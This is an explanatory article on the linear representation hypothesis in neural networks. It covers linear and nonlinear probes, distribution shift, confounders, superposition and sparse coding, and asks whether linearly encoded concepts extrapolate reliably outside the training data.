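# Do linearly encoded concepts extrapolate more reliably than nonlinearly encoded ones?

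## Linear encoding, linear readout and extrapolation

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input. In a language model the pieces are tokens (words or fragments of words), and one activation commonly holds several thousand numbers. A single number rarely has a meaning people can name. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, therefore look for patterns across the whole list that correlate with a concept, such as whether a statement is true, whether a film review is favourable, or how many objects a picture shows.

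The pattern researchers look for most often is a direction. An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed vector in that space. According to the linear representation hypothesis, networks represent concepts as such directions, so the point moves along one vector as the concept's value changes. The idea goes back to word vectors of the early 2010s, in which the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equalled the step from "man" to "woman". Even in word vectors, this regularity was uneven. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one set of such analogies but less than 30% on a larger benchmark. They also counted 447 papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2025, up from 2 in 2022, and found that a substantial share based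 their methods on it without testing it.

Much of the appeal of linear encoding is that a direction found in one dataset might also work outside it. For example, labelled examples of lies tend to come from a few contrived settings, but people want a lie detector that works everywhere else too. If a concept's values lie along a straight line, a short segment determines the rest of the line, whereas a curve can change direction beyond the data. This is why people expect linearly encoded concepts to extrapolate more reliably. But both "linear" and "extrapolate" can mean several things here.

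### How a probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe, which gives an activation h the score s = w·h + b. This is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with weights w, plus a constant b.

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained a linear probe in a typical way. They took 500 medical exam questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and had a language model write each pair in four styles, from textbook prose to internet slang. They then asked four other language models whether each answer was correct and saved the activation at the last token of that question. To choose w and b, they used logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and adjusts the weights to make that probability high for right answers and low for wrong ones. A penalty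 on large weights reduces overfitting. They trained the probe on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on the other 100 in all four styles. As a check, they shuffled the labels and trained again, and performance fell to chance.

A difference-of-means direction is the average activation of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, and it requires no fitting. A nonlinear probe, usually a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds a layer between the activation and the score, so its boundary can be curved.

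Mishra and colleagues report results as AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, it doesn't show whether a detector's threshold is badly placed. Suppose that positive examples score above 0.7 and negative ones below 0.3, and that in a new setting every score drops by 0.6. AUROC stays at 1 because the order is the same, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 no longer flags anything. The medical probes came close to this. For the model Llama-3-8B, the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patients' wording, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on slang. AUROC changed much less, falling from 0.81 on textbook prose to between 0.68 and 0.73 on the other styles. A good AUROC on new data is evidence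 that the direction still ranks examples, but a working detector also needs a threshold that suits the new data.

### Four claims under one word

Writers often use "linearity" for several different properties. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), for instance, uses it for three: probes can read concepts, adding vectors can steer outputs, and activations are sums of concept vectors. Some of these can hold without the others, so it helps to name each separately. In the table, h is an activation, zᵢ is the value of concept i, and aᵢ is that concept's vector.

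| Term | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly decodable | On a given set of data, some w and b make w·h + b positive when the concept is present and negative when it is absent | A probe separates true from false statements about cities |
| Linearly represented | h(with concept) − h(without) = v, whatever else is present | "King" to "queen" and "uncle" to "aunt" are the same step |
| Additive | h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ | "Happy cat" is the happy vector plus the cat vector |
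| Linearly accessible | One fixed bᵢ keeps bᵢ·h within a small error of zᵢ for every combination of the other concepts | One cat probe works for happy cats, wet cats and cats on the moon |

Linear decodability is the weakest of these claims, and the one that probing experiments usually establish. Lee and colleagues argue that it has no definite meaning until one specifies the model, layer, concept and data. It can also arise without training. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, simulated a network with random weights. Once the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the two hidden quantities behind its inputs almost perfectly. A weighted sum of enough varied features can fit nearly any smooth target, so an accurate probe is weak evidence of how the network organises its activations.

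A concept is linearly represented if a given change in it always shifts the network's representation by the same vector. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) uses a slightly looser definition, in which the shift can vary in length but must always point in the same direction. A concept can also be linear within each kind of input but not across them. In *Do vision models know that three is three?*, Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) call this fragmented linearity. For example, a network may have one direction for the change from two to three in handwritten digits and a different one in photographs of raised fingers.

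Additivity concerns all the concepts together. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) write it as z = Ac, where z is the activation, c lists the concept values and the columns of A are the concept vectors. A change δ in the concepts then moves the activation by Aδ from any starting point. This is the rationale for steering vectors, which researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour as it runs. Additivity is also the premise of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are networks trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions.

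It would be natural to suppose that additive concepts are always linearly accessible. They are not, and Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show why by expanding the probe's output:

bᵢ·h = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum over all other concepts j of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

The sum at the end is interference from everything else in the input. The probe removes this interference only if it is at right angles to the other concepts' vectors, so it may have to point in a different direction from its own concept's vector. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0) to a two-number activation and "happy" adds (1, 1). The right cat probe is (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector.

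When there are more concepts than dimensions, a condition known as superposition, no set of probes can eliminate all the interference between concepts, but the interference may be tolerable if few concepts are active at once. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, requires only a threshold above every inactive concept's score and below every active one's. Under superposition, concepts can be encoded additively without being linearly accessible. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* that compressing many concepts into few dimensions can turn a boundary that was linear in the concepts into a nonlinear one.

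### Encodings that are not linear

A network can store a compass heading θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. This is a curved encoding, and no single direction represents the heading. Any weighted sum of the two coordinates rises over half the circle and falls over the other half, so almost every heading shares its score with another. Language models represent the days of the week in a similar ring. The days are still linearly decodable, because a straight cut can separate any one of seven points on a circle from the other six, and a set of seven linear probes would therefore identify the day without error. But there is no fixed vector that can be added to any day to get the next one.

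A linear probe fails more completely on exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two features is present. If each feature has its own axis, the true cases are at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the false cases are at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, but a small MLP can. If the network itself computes the exclusive-or and gives the result its own direction, the concept becomes linearly decodable, perhaps one layer later.

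The boundary between linear and curved encodings is less sharp than these examples suggest. In *How to track your tangent space* (2026), ordinary concept vectors form curved shapes when their strengths rise and fall together across the data, and a weaker form of the hypothesis allows curved components alongside straight ones. A circle lies in a plane, so two linear probes can recover a point's coordinates on it, and only the last step from coordinates to angle is nonlinear.

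### What changes between training and use

A distribution shift is any difference between the data used to fit a probe or vector and the data it is later used on. The later data are called out-of-distribution, and a probe or vector extrapolates if it still works on them. Three kinds of shift are worth distinguishing.

The concept's value may fall outside the training range. For example, a quantity probe trained on numbers up to 50 may be applied to 500, or a heading probe fitted between north and north-east may be applied to south. If quantity is represented linearly, the larger value lies further along the same line. If heading is represented on a circle, a linear probe's score rises for a while and then falls as the heading turns further from the training range.

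Familiar concepts may also appear in unfamiliar combinations, which is a compositional shift. Barin-Pacela and colleagues create one by training on inputs where concept 1 appears with 2, and 2 with 3, then testing on inputs where 1 appears with 3. The test inputs create interference that was absent in training, even though they contain no new concept values.

The context may also change, including the topic, the wording of the prompt, the length of the text, or the conversation so far. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long inputs and conversations of many turns. Context shifts are the hardest kind to study because many things change at once. A second dataset typically differs from the first in style, subject, difficulty and how its wrong answers were written, which is why Mishra and colleagues varied style, medical specialty and source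 one at a time. Some context shifts are probably compositional shifts, but checking this would require a full list of a language model's concepts, which nobody has.

All three kinds of shift can expose a confounder, a feature that correlates with the concept in the training data but may not elsewhere. If every false statement in the training set contains "not", a probe for falsehood may largely detect negation. Linear encoding does not prevent this. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that even when a concept has a clean direction, the direction recovered from a limited set of contrasting examples may include other factors that happened to occur alongside the concept.

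### Encoding, readout and control

Whether a concept extrapolates involves three separate questions: whether the model encodes the concept in the same way after the shift, whether the observer's probe still decodes it, and whether changing the encoding still changes the model's behavior.

A probe can fail because of a confounder or a misplaced threshold even when the encoding has not changed. It can also keep working when the model does not use the information the probe reads. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation from its use, and stress that probing alone cannot establish use, which requires intervening on the activation and observing the output.

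One also cannot simply steer with a probe's weights. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length, and that turning one into the other requires an extra assumption about how to measure angles and lengths. In the cat example, the probe (1, −1) reads "cat" perfectly but would be a poor steering vector. Adding it to an activation raises "cat" by two units but also lowers "happy" by one, because (1, −1) = 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1).

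Experiments do not always show which of the three has failed. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a factuality direction on simple yes/no questions and then replayed a conversation about machine consciousness to the model. For questions on that subject, factual and non-factual answers swapped sides along the direction, while answers to general science questions mostly stayed on their original sides. The model's encoding of factuality may have reversed for that topic, or the direction may always have tracked something close to factuality, such as which answer suits the role the model is playing. Either would be equally bad for someone relying on the probe, but only the first would be a failure of the encoding.

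### What a failed linear probe does not show

A linear probe's failure does not show that a network lacks a linear code, because researchers may have probed for the wrong concept. A well-known example is a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Lee and colleagues recount that linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence of a nonlinear code. Linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. Colour follows from ownership and whose turn it is by an exclusive-or rule, so the network's linear code for ownership did not let a linear probe read colour reliably.

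A probe can also fail on a fully linear encoding because its training data left out a combination of concepts. Suppose "dog" adds (1, 0) to the activation, "snow" adds (0, 1) and "night" adds (−1, −1), with at most two of them in any picture. The training data include every combination except a dog at night. A probe that predicts "dog" when the first coordinate exceeds 0.5 makes no mistakes on these data, and no other linear boundary separates the classes by a wider margin. But a dog at night gives (0, −1), so the probe misses it. The weights (2, −1) with the same cutoff would classify every combination correctly, but the training data gave no reason to choose them.

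The researcher may instead have read the wrong layer or had too few examples, or the network may not encode the concept at all.

Refitting a linear probe on data from the new setting helps narrow down why the old one failed. If the new probe succeeds with nearly the same weights, the old one probably had a threshold problem. If it succeeds with very different weights, either the encoding changed or the old probe relied on a confounder or on a limited set of combinations. A nonlinear encoding is a serious possibility if linear probes fail even with ample data from the new setting and a nonlinear probe succeeds on the same activations. Even then, interference from superposition or a label as badly chosen as "black" could produce the same result.

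## What theory says a linear encoding guarantees outside the training data

The case for expecting linearly encoded concepts to extrapolate rests on three premises:

1. Each concept adds a fixed vector to the activation, whatever else the input contains.
2. Because the vector is fixed, a direction that is right in one setting is right in every other.
3. A direction has few unknowns, so a modest number of examples is enough to find it.

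If all three premises hold, a researcher could find a direction for truth using statements about geography and then apply it to legal testimony. But each premise can fail, and some can fail even when the encoding is perfectly linear.

### Why the premises are plausible

Additivity alone is a weak assumption, because the same activations can be written as sums in infinitely many ways. If the activation is Az, where z lists the concept values and the columns of A are their vectors, then it is also (AM)(M⁻¹z) for any invertible matrix M. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that this second expression describes different concepts with different vectors. Requiring z to be sparse narrows the options. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defines the linear representation hypothesis as f(x) = Az(x), where only a few entries of z(x) are nonzero for any input x and A is regular enough for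 those entries to be recovered.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer a reason why training might produce a linear code. They treat text as the product of hidden, discrete concepts and suppose that a language model has learned to predict the next token perfectly. The model computes the log-probability of a token y as f(x)·g(y) minus a normalising term, where f(x) is its final activation for the text x and g(y) is a vector it stores for that token. Subtracting one token's log-probability from another's cancels the normalising term and leaves a dot product with f(x). Given enough sufficiently different tokens, these dot products determine f(x) completely. Liu and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to write the same log-probabilities in terms of concepts, which gives

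f(x) ≈ A[log p(c | x)] + b

The bracket lists the log-probability, given the text, of every possible combination of concept values c. The approximation holds under several conditions, including that the text and its next token together nearly determine which concepts are present. Liu and colleagues argue that concept directions, steering vectors and linear probes all follow from this single linear map.

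The result applies only to the final layer, while researchers often probe middle layers. It also assumes that the model predicts the next token correctly, so it gives no guarantee for unfamiliar text that the model predicts badly.

If the code is additive, the other two premises follow mostly by arithmetic. Subtracting the activations of two inputs that differ in only one concept gives that concept's vector, so one pair is enough to find it. Reading a concept takes more data. A linear score on an activation of 4,096 numbers has 4,097 unknowns: 4,096 weights and a constant. If some linear score is correct everywhere, 4,097 examples with exact concept values and no redundancy among them will identify it. In practice, inputs that differ in exactly one concept are rare, and most labels are yes or no rather than exact values.

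### Local and global linearity

Researchers usually test a probe or steering vector on data similar to the data they used to make it. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, point out that success on such data is evidence only of local linearity. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range, just as a small piece of a circle looks straight.

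The network in the earlier example stores a compass heading θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ). A researcher who has data only for headings between 0° and 20° might use the second coordinate as a linear probe, since sin θ is close to θ for small angles measured in radians. At 20° the probe gives 19.6°, an error small enough for experimental noise to hide, so the researcher would not see that the encoding is curved even in this range. At 90° the probe gives 57.3°, and at 180° it gives 0°.

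The same problem arises if a concept adds the same vector in every kind of text a researcher has collected but a different vector in some other kind. Sonthalia and colleagues' fragmented linearity is an example.

Tan and colleagues conclude that steering vectors can generalise well to new settings only if representations are globally linear. They add that global linearity may not be enough, because people might not be able to interpret the concepts a model represents linearly, or extract them with steering methods. The first claim is a little too strong, because a vector can transfer from one prompt to another if the encoding is roughly straight across those two prompts, even if it curves elsewhere. Each successful transfer widens the range over which the encoding is known to be straight, but no finite number of transfers shows that it is straight everywhere.

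### What nonlinear probes do outside their data

When a concept's encoding might be curved, a nonlinear probe is often the safer choice within the training data because it can follow the curve. Outside the training data, the most common kind of nonlinear probe becomes linear and can no longer do so.

The units in an MLP typically compute max(0, w·x + b), a function called a ReLU. Suppose the input moves outward from the origin along a direction v, so that x = tv with t increasing. Each unit then computes max(0, t(w·v) + b). Once t is large enough, the sign of w·v decides whether the unit is on or off, and the unit never switches again. Its output is then either zero or a straight line in t, and a sum of such outputs is also a straight line.

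Every ReLU network must therefore eventually become linear along each ray. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that this happens soon. They proved that for a two-layer network trained by gradient descent, in the limit of infinite width, the deviation from a constant slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the distance along the ray. They also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to the networks' predictions outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variance, and the predictions often became linear close to the edge of the data.

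ReLU networks therefore cannot extrapolate most curves. A network trained on y = x² between −1 and 1 might fit that range perfectly, but if it continues in a straight line with the curve's slope at x = 1, it predicts 5 at x = 3 instead of 9. Xu and colleagues found similar failures for quadratic, cosine and square-root targets.

An MLP can extrapolate a linear target, but it needs more varied training data than a linear model does. Suppose the target is y = x and all the training inputs are positive. A linear model can fit the data only with y = x, which is also correct for negative inputs. An MLP can fit them just as well with max(0, x), which gives zero for every negative input. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised network learns a linear target correctly everywhere if the training data cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some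 input dimensions took only positive values or when one dimension never changed. They connect this to spurious correlations. For example, if camels appear only in deserts, the training data contain no examples in the direction of a camel on grass.

When a concept has a linear readout and the training set is narrow, a linear probe has an advantage over an MLP. If the concept is encoded nonlinearly, neither probe is guaranteed to work outside the training data. The theorems do not apply exactly to probing, because they concern regression with squared error and most probes are classifiers. Many language models also rescale activations to a fixed length before passing them to the next layer. After rescaling, unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones in direction but not in distance from the origin, so how many directions the training data cover matters more than how the probe behaves far from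 the origin.

A nonlinear function can still extrapolate if it has the right form. Xu and colleagues found that networks with tanh units extrapolated a tanh target when the training range was wide enough. In the compass example, a probe that reads both coordinates and computes the angle from them works around the whole circle. Knowing the shape of the encoding makes extrapolation possible, and a straight line is the simplest shape to assume.

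### A confounder in a perfectly linear code

Even when the encoding is globally linear, a researcher can choose the wrong direction. Let the activation be

h = (c, 2s)

where c is the concept of interest and s is a nuisance feature. Both take the values +1 and −1. Each has its own axis, each adds the same vector in every context, and the two do not interfere. In the training data, s equals c in 90% of cases.

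Among the positive examples, c is 1 and s averages 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the average activation is (1, 1.6). Among the negative examples it is (−1, −1.6). The difference-of-means direction is therefore (2, 3.2), and the score of an activation is

(2, 3.2)·(c, 2s) = 2c + 6.4s

The second term is always larger in magnitude than the first, so the score has the same sign as s, and the probe detects the nuisance feature. It is right whenever s equals c, which gives 90% accuracy in training. If the correlation reverses and s equals c in only 10% of cases, accuracy falls to 10%. The direction (1, 0) is 100% accurate in both settings.

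Measured by AUROC, the probe looks even better before the shift. Its score can take only four values, 8.4, 4.4, −4.4 and −8.4. Comparing the scores of positive and negative examples gives an AUROC of 0.99 in training and 0.19 after the reversal. A researcher who saw 0.99 on held-out data from the same source would have little reason to suspect a problem.

The direction found depends on the fitting method. The 10% of exceptions show that c, not s, determines the label, and logistic regression without a penalty will converge on (1, 0), the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. A very strong penalty on large weights pushes it back towards the difference-of-means direction. Reweighting the training data so that s is equally common in both classes also corrects the difference of means, which becomes (2, 0), but this requires knowing about s. If s equalled c in every training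 case, no method could distinguish them using the training data alone.

### Exclusive-or features

A nuisance feature that never varies in the training data can still make a probe unreliable. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, explained how in the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*. Suppose a model has separate directions for a feature a, an unrelated feature b, and their exclusive-or, "a xor b". For example, a might be "this statement is true" and b might be "this statement contains the word 'not'". If b is false throughout the training data, "a xor b" is true exactly when a is true, so no probe can be trained to distinguish the two on that data.

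The arithmetic resembles the confounder example. Write +1 for true and −1 for false, let x stand for "a xor b", and let the activation be (a, b, x). In training, b is −1 and x equals a, so every activation has the form (a, −1, a). The difference-of-means direction for a is (2, 0, 2), which gives a score of 2a + 2x = 4a, so its sign always matches a. When b is +1, x equals −a and the score is 2a − 2a = 0 for every input, so the probe can only guess, even though it gives b no weight.

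In practice, linear probes often keep working when the setting changes. This argument predicts that they should fail after almost any change, because a training set holds so many features constant. The most likely explanation is that exclusive-or features have much shorter vectors than the features they combine. If the third coordinate is rx instead of x, the score becomes 2a(1 + r²) in training and 2a(1 − r²) once b is true. With r = 0.3, it shrinks by only about a sixth, from 2.18 to 1.82. With r above 1, the probe would get every answer backwards once b is true. A weak exclusive-or feature therefore narrows the gap between the classes, which matters most when the activations are noisy or the threshold leaves little margin.

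Marks also tested whether language models have such directions, using LLaMA-2-13B and statements about cities, such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela", each preceded by "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present, a combination with no obvious use to the model. In a copy of the model with shuffled weights, the probes did no better than 75%, which a probe can reach without any exclusive-or feature by detecting whether at least one of the words is present. So random weights do not seem to explain this result, although Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation shows that they can make a feature linearly decodable. In the discussion below the post, another researcher reported a weaker result from a different model, using names and the sentiment of product reviews, where probes scored above 90% on each feature but at most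 75% on the exclusive-or. Language models do seem to have such directions in some cases, but perhaps not in general.

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether this is a new problem. One argued that it is an ordinary spurious correlation, since a and "a xor b" occur together in the training data. Marks accepted that description but saw a practical difference, because nobody can balance a dataset against every logical combination of its features. Balancing is easier for pairs of features, because "a xor b" is uncorrelated with a if b is independent of a and true half the time. Varying each feature separately is therefore enough for pairs, but not for combinations of three or more.

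Exclusive-or directions also show that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a concept. The activation (a, b, x), where x is "a xor b", is additive in its three features. But switching a from false to true shifts it by (2, 0, 2) when b is false and by (2, 0, −2) when b is true, so a is not linearly represented under the definition that requires the same shift in every context. One commenter suggested that models may compute a slightly differently depending on whether b is present. This is equivalent to having an exclusive-or direction, because if a's vector changes with b, the change serves as a direction for "a xor b". Detecting such a direction with a probe therefore shows that a is not represented linearly across all contexts.

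### How many dimensions a linear probe needs

The examples so far give every feature its own axis. Language models probably use superposition, so each probe picks up interference from other concepts. How much the interference matters depends on the number of concepts m, the number k active at once, and the number of dimensions d.

Garg and colleagues worked out how many dimensions d are needed for linear probes to recover every concept to within an error ε, whichever k concepts are active. Suppose no two concept vectors overlap by more than μ. In the worst case, all the overlaps shift a score in the same direction, by a total of about kμ. To keep this shift below ε, μ must be at most ε/k. Fitting m vectors with overlaps that small takes roughly (log m)/μ² dimensions, which is k² log m/ε². Garg and colleagues proved that no other arrangement does much better, since at least (k²/log k) log(m/k)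 dimensions are necessary, ignoring constants. Adding a constant and an activation function to each probe does not change this requirement much.

When at most k of m concepts are active, nonlinear recovery requires only about k log(m/k) dimensions. This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the study of how to reconstruct sparse signals from few measurements. Among the lists of concept values that reproduce the activation, the method looks for the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. Because it fits all the concepts together rather than scoring each separately, it can attribute interference to the concept that caused it.

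Barin-Pacela and colleagues apply these formulas to a million concepts with 100 active at once. Nonlinear recovery then needs about 920 dimensions, and linear recovery needs about 20,000. A typical language model's activation has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. If these numbers are realistic, a model could encode every concept linearly without making them all readable by linear probes.

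The figures are only illustrative, because they set the unknown constants in the formulas to 1. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' simulations, the constant for nonlinear recovery was closer to 2, which would raise 920 to about 1,840. The figure for linear recovery is less reliable still, because Garg and colleagues proved their lower bound only for errors ε above √5 k^1.5/√m, which is 2.2 in this example, while the concept values lie between −1 and 1. Nobody knows how many concepts a real model has active at once, but Garg and colleagues had in mind far fewer than this example assumes, on the order of log m, or about 14 for a million concepts. With 14 active, the same formulas give about 160 dimensions for nonlinear recovery and 830 for linear recovery, and both fit easily into 4,096.

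The worst case may also be rare. Vompa considers concept vectors that point in random directions, with a set of active concepts fixed in advance. Overlaps are then negative as often as positive and mostly cancel, so the interference from k concepts grows with √k rather than k. The number of dimensions needed for a high chance of success is proportional to k log m instead of k² log m.

Researchers also usually want to read only one concept. In a random code with 4,096 dimensions and 100 concepts active at strength 1, the interference on a single probe has a standard deviation of √(100/4,096), or about 0.16. A threshold of 0.5, halfway between absent and present, is 3.2 standard deviations from either value, so the probe errs on roughly 7 inputs in 10,000. That error rate works very well for a common concept. But if 100 of a million concepts are active at once, the average concept is present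 in only 1 input in 10,000, and a probe for it would produce about seven false alarms for every correct detection.

This calculation assumes that overlaps are random, which is doubtful in a trained model. Vompa notes that concepts that often occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December", can have similar vectors. The overlap then helps a probe for one concept, because the other is evidence for it. In "Christmas in July", December is absent, so a probe that relied on the overlap may miss Christmas. Training that makes concepts easier to read in familiar combinations could therefore make them harder to read in unfamiliar ones.

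### Withheld combinations in simulation

Barin-Pacela and colleagues studied such unfamiliar combinations directly, beginning with a case small enough to work by hand. Three concepts share two dimensions, and two of the concepts are active at a time. One version of their example has the vectors

a₁ = (2, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The active concepts take values between 0 and 1, and the probe must detect when z₁, the value of concept 1, exceeds 0.5. In the training data, concept 1 appears with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 never appear together.

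To be correct on the first pair, the probe's score must not depend on concept 2, so its weights must be at right angles to a₂. In two dimensions this fixes the probe's direction, and its score is z₁ − 0.5z₃. The probe is perfect in training because concepts 1 and 3 are never active together. When they are, z₃ lowers the score, and the probe fires only if z₁ exceeds 0.5 + 0.5z₃. It misses half of the cases it should catch, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. All of its errors are missed detections, which are more dangerous than false alarms if concept 1 is something harmful.

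More training data would not fix the linear probe. To ignore both concept 2 and concept 3, the probe would have to be at right angles to both of their vectors. Those vectors span the plane, so only the zero vector meets that condition. A nonlinear method can recover the values because the three pairs of concepts occupy separate wedges of the plane. An activation's position shows which pair is active, and solving two equations then gives the two concepts' values.

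In their larger simulations, Barin-Pacela and colleagues used random vectors to mix between 50 and 10,000 concepts into fewer dimensions. Concept 1 appeared only with concepts from the first half of the list during training, and only with concepts from the second half during testing. The task was again to detect whether z₁ exceeded 0.5.

One study compared linear probes with sparse coding, which breaks each activation into a few concepts and passes their values to a classifier. Sparse coding needs a dictionary, which is a list of the concept vectors. If the dictionary is available, the method starts with a guess at the concept values, then repeatedly adjusts them all to reproduce the activation better and sets the small ones to zero, typically for 100 iterations or more. If the true dictionary is unknown, the method has to learn one by alternating between estimating the concept values and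 improving the vectors.

On the withheld combinations, the linear probe reached an accuracy of 0.83. Sparse coding reached 0.92 with a learned dictionary and up to about 500 concepts, and about 0.97 with the true dictionary at every size. So the activations contained information about new combinations that the linear probe failed to use. Still, the probe kept most of its accuracy in a simulation designed to expose its weakness.

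At larger scales, sparse coding with a learned dictionary fell behind the linear probe. With 10,000 concepts, the correlation between the concept values it recovered and the true ones was only about 0.3. It performed similarly on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that the difficulty was learning so many vectors rather than generalising. A linear probe avoids this problem because it is trained on labels for a single concept and doesn't have to learn the others.

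Some of the linear probe's drop in accuracy may come from a misplaced threshold. In a related test, the AUROC of linear readouts on withheld combinations stayed near 0.93 as the number of concepts grew, so positive examples still mostly scored higher than negative ones. This evidence is only suggestive, because those readouts were trained to predict the concept's exact value, while the accuracy figures come from classifiers trained on yes/no labels.

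Classifiers trained on the output of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had no consistent advantage over linear probes on the raw activations at any scale, which is worse than the SAEs' design would suggest. Barin-Pacela and colleagues traced the failure mainly to the dictionary, the SAE's set of learned vectors, because many of them pointed in the wrong directions. An SAE computes its features in a single pass through a trained encoder, whereas sparse coding solves for them iteratively on each input. Replacing the encoder with the iterative method while keeping the learned vectors barely improved recovery. With 5,000 concepts, 10 of them active, a standard SAE switched on about 120 features, and only about 1% of those were correct. A variant restricted to 10 features did better with 100 concepts, where most of its vectors were close to the true ones, but with 5,000 only 3% of the features it chose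 were correct. More training data did not close the gap.

Vompa adds that interference restricts a standard SAE's encoder much as it restricts a linear probe, because the encoder applies one linear step followed by a simple cutoff. Vompa built a version that refines its estimate repeatedly. On CLIP, an image model, this raised the share of variance the SAE could reconstruct from 70% to 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, it made no difference to reconstruction, and with 8 or 16 rounds the reconstructed activations harmed the model's predictions slightly more than the standard SAE's did. These tests used familiar data, so they do not show whether refinement helps with new combinations.

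Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried sparse coding on language models, using eight text-classification datasets on subjects such as news topics, professions and product reviews. On the small model Pythia-70M, average accuracy was 92.4% for sparse coding and 92.2% for both linear probes and SAEs. On Gemma-2-2B, it was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for linear probes and 94.6% for SAEs. Sparse coding beat linear probes by only 0.2 percentage points on each model, and the tests don't measure extrapolation. As the researchers acknowledge, the tests contain no compositional shift, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural language. Building one would require knowing which concepts each text contains, which is much easier with artificial images than with ordinary prose.

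## Tests on image models whose true factors are known

The images in the 3D Shapes dataset are computer-generated, so the factors that determine each one are known. Each image shows one object in a room, and the images vary in six factors: floor colour, wall colour and object colour (ten values each), object size (eight), object shape (four) and camera angle (15). The dataset has one image for each of the 480,000 combinations, so a researcher can fit a probe on some combinations and test it on others, knowing exactly which factors differ.

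Even when the true factors are known, changing one of them can change much of the image. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021) reports tests on images in which one factor at a time was outside its training range. In MPI3D, a dataset of robot arm pictures, camera height had a large effect on performance because raising the camera moves everything in the image.

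### How much of an activation the factors explain

A linear probe can be accurate whether its factor dominates the activation or accounts for only a sliver of it. Kutluozen and colleagues define a stronger property than linear decodability. A network is a linear world model of a set of factors if its activation for an image x has the form

f(x) = Wz(x) + μ + ε(x)

Here z(x) lists the factors' values, normalized to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Each column of W is one factor's vector, and μ is a constant. The remainder ε(x) must be uncorrelated with the factors and vary little compared with Wz(x). This condition resembles additivity, but it also requires the listed factors to account for most of the variation in the activation.

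At the other extreme is a kernel machine, a large collection of varied nonlinear features in which every factor happens to equal some weighted sum of the features. A wide network with random weights is an example, which is why linear probes can read it so well. If each unit computes a random function of the image, a smooth quantity, such as an object's position, typically equals a weighted average over all the units that could be drawn. A network with d units contains a sample of them, and applying the same weighting to the sample estimates the average, much as a poll estimates a national vote. The expected squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/d. More factors, or less smooth ones, require more units.

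Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to tell these cases apart:

- **Reverse predictivity** uses linear regression to predict the activation from the factors. The score is R², the share of variance explained: 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that. Suppose an activation has 100 uncorrelated numbers of equal variance, two of which are the factors. A linear probe reads both factors perfectly, but the reverse R² is only 0.02.
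- **Spectral concentration** looks at the directions in which the activations vary most, taking as many directions as there are factors. It rescales them to equal variance and measures how much of their variation is linear in the factors.
- **Transfer** fits a probe under one condition and tests it under another.

A low score is evidence against a linear world model of the chosen factors, but a factor that the network encodes faithfully along a curve also scores low. A high score is not enough to establish a linear world model. Only transfer measures extrapolation directly. Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration describe geometry, so they help predict extrapolation only if networks that score well on them also transfer well.

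### Similar extrapolation from different geometries

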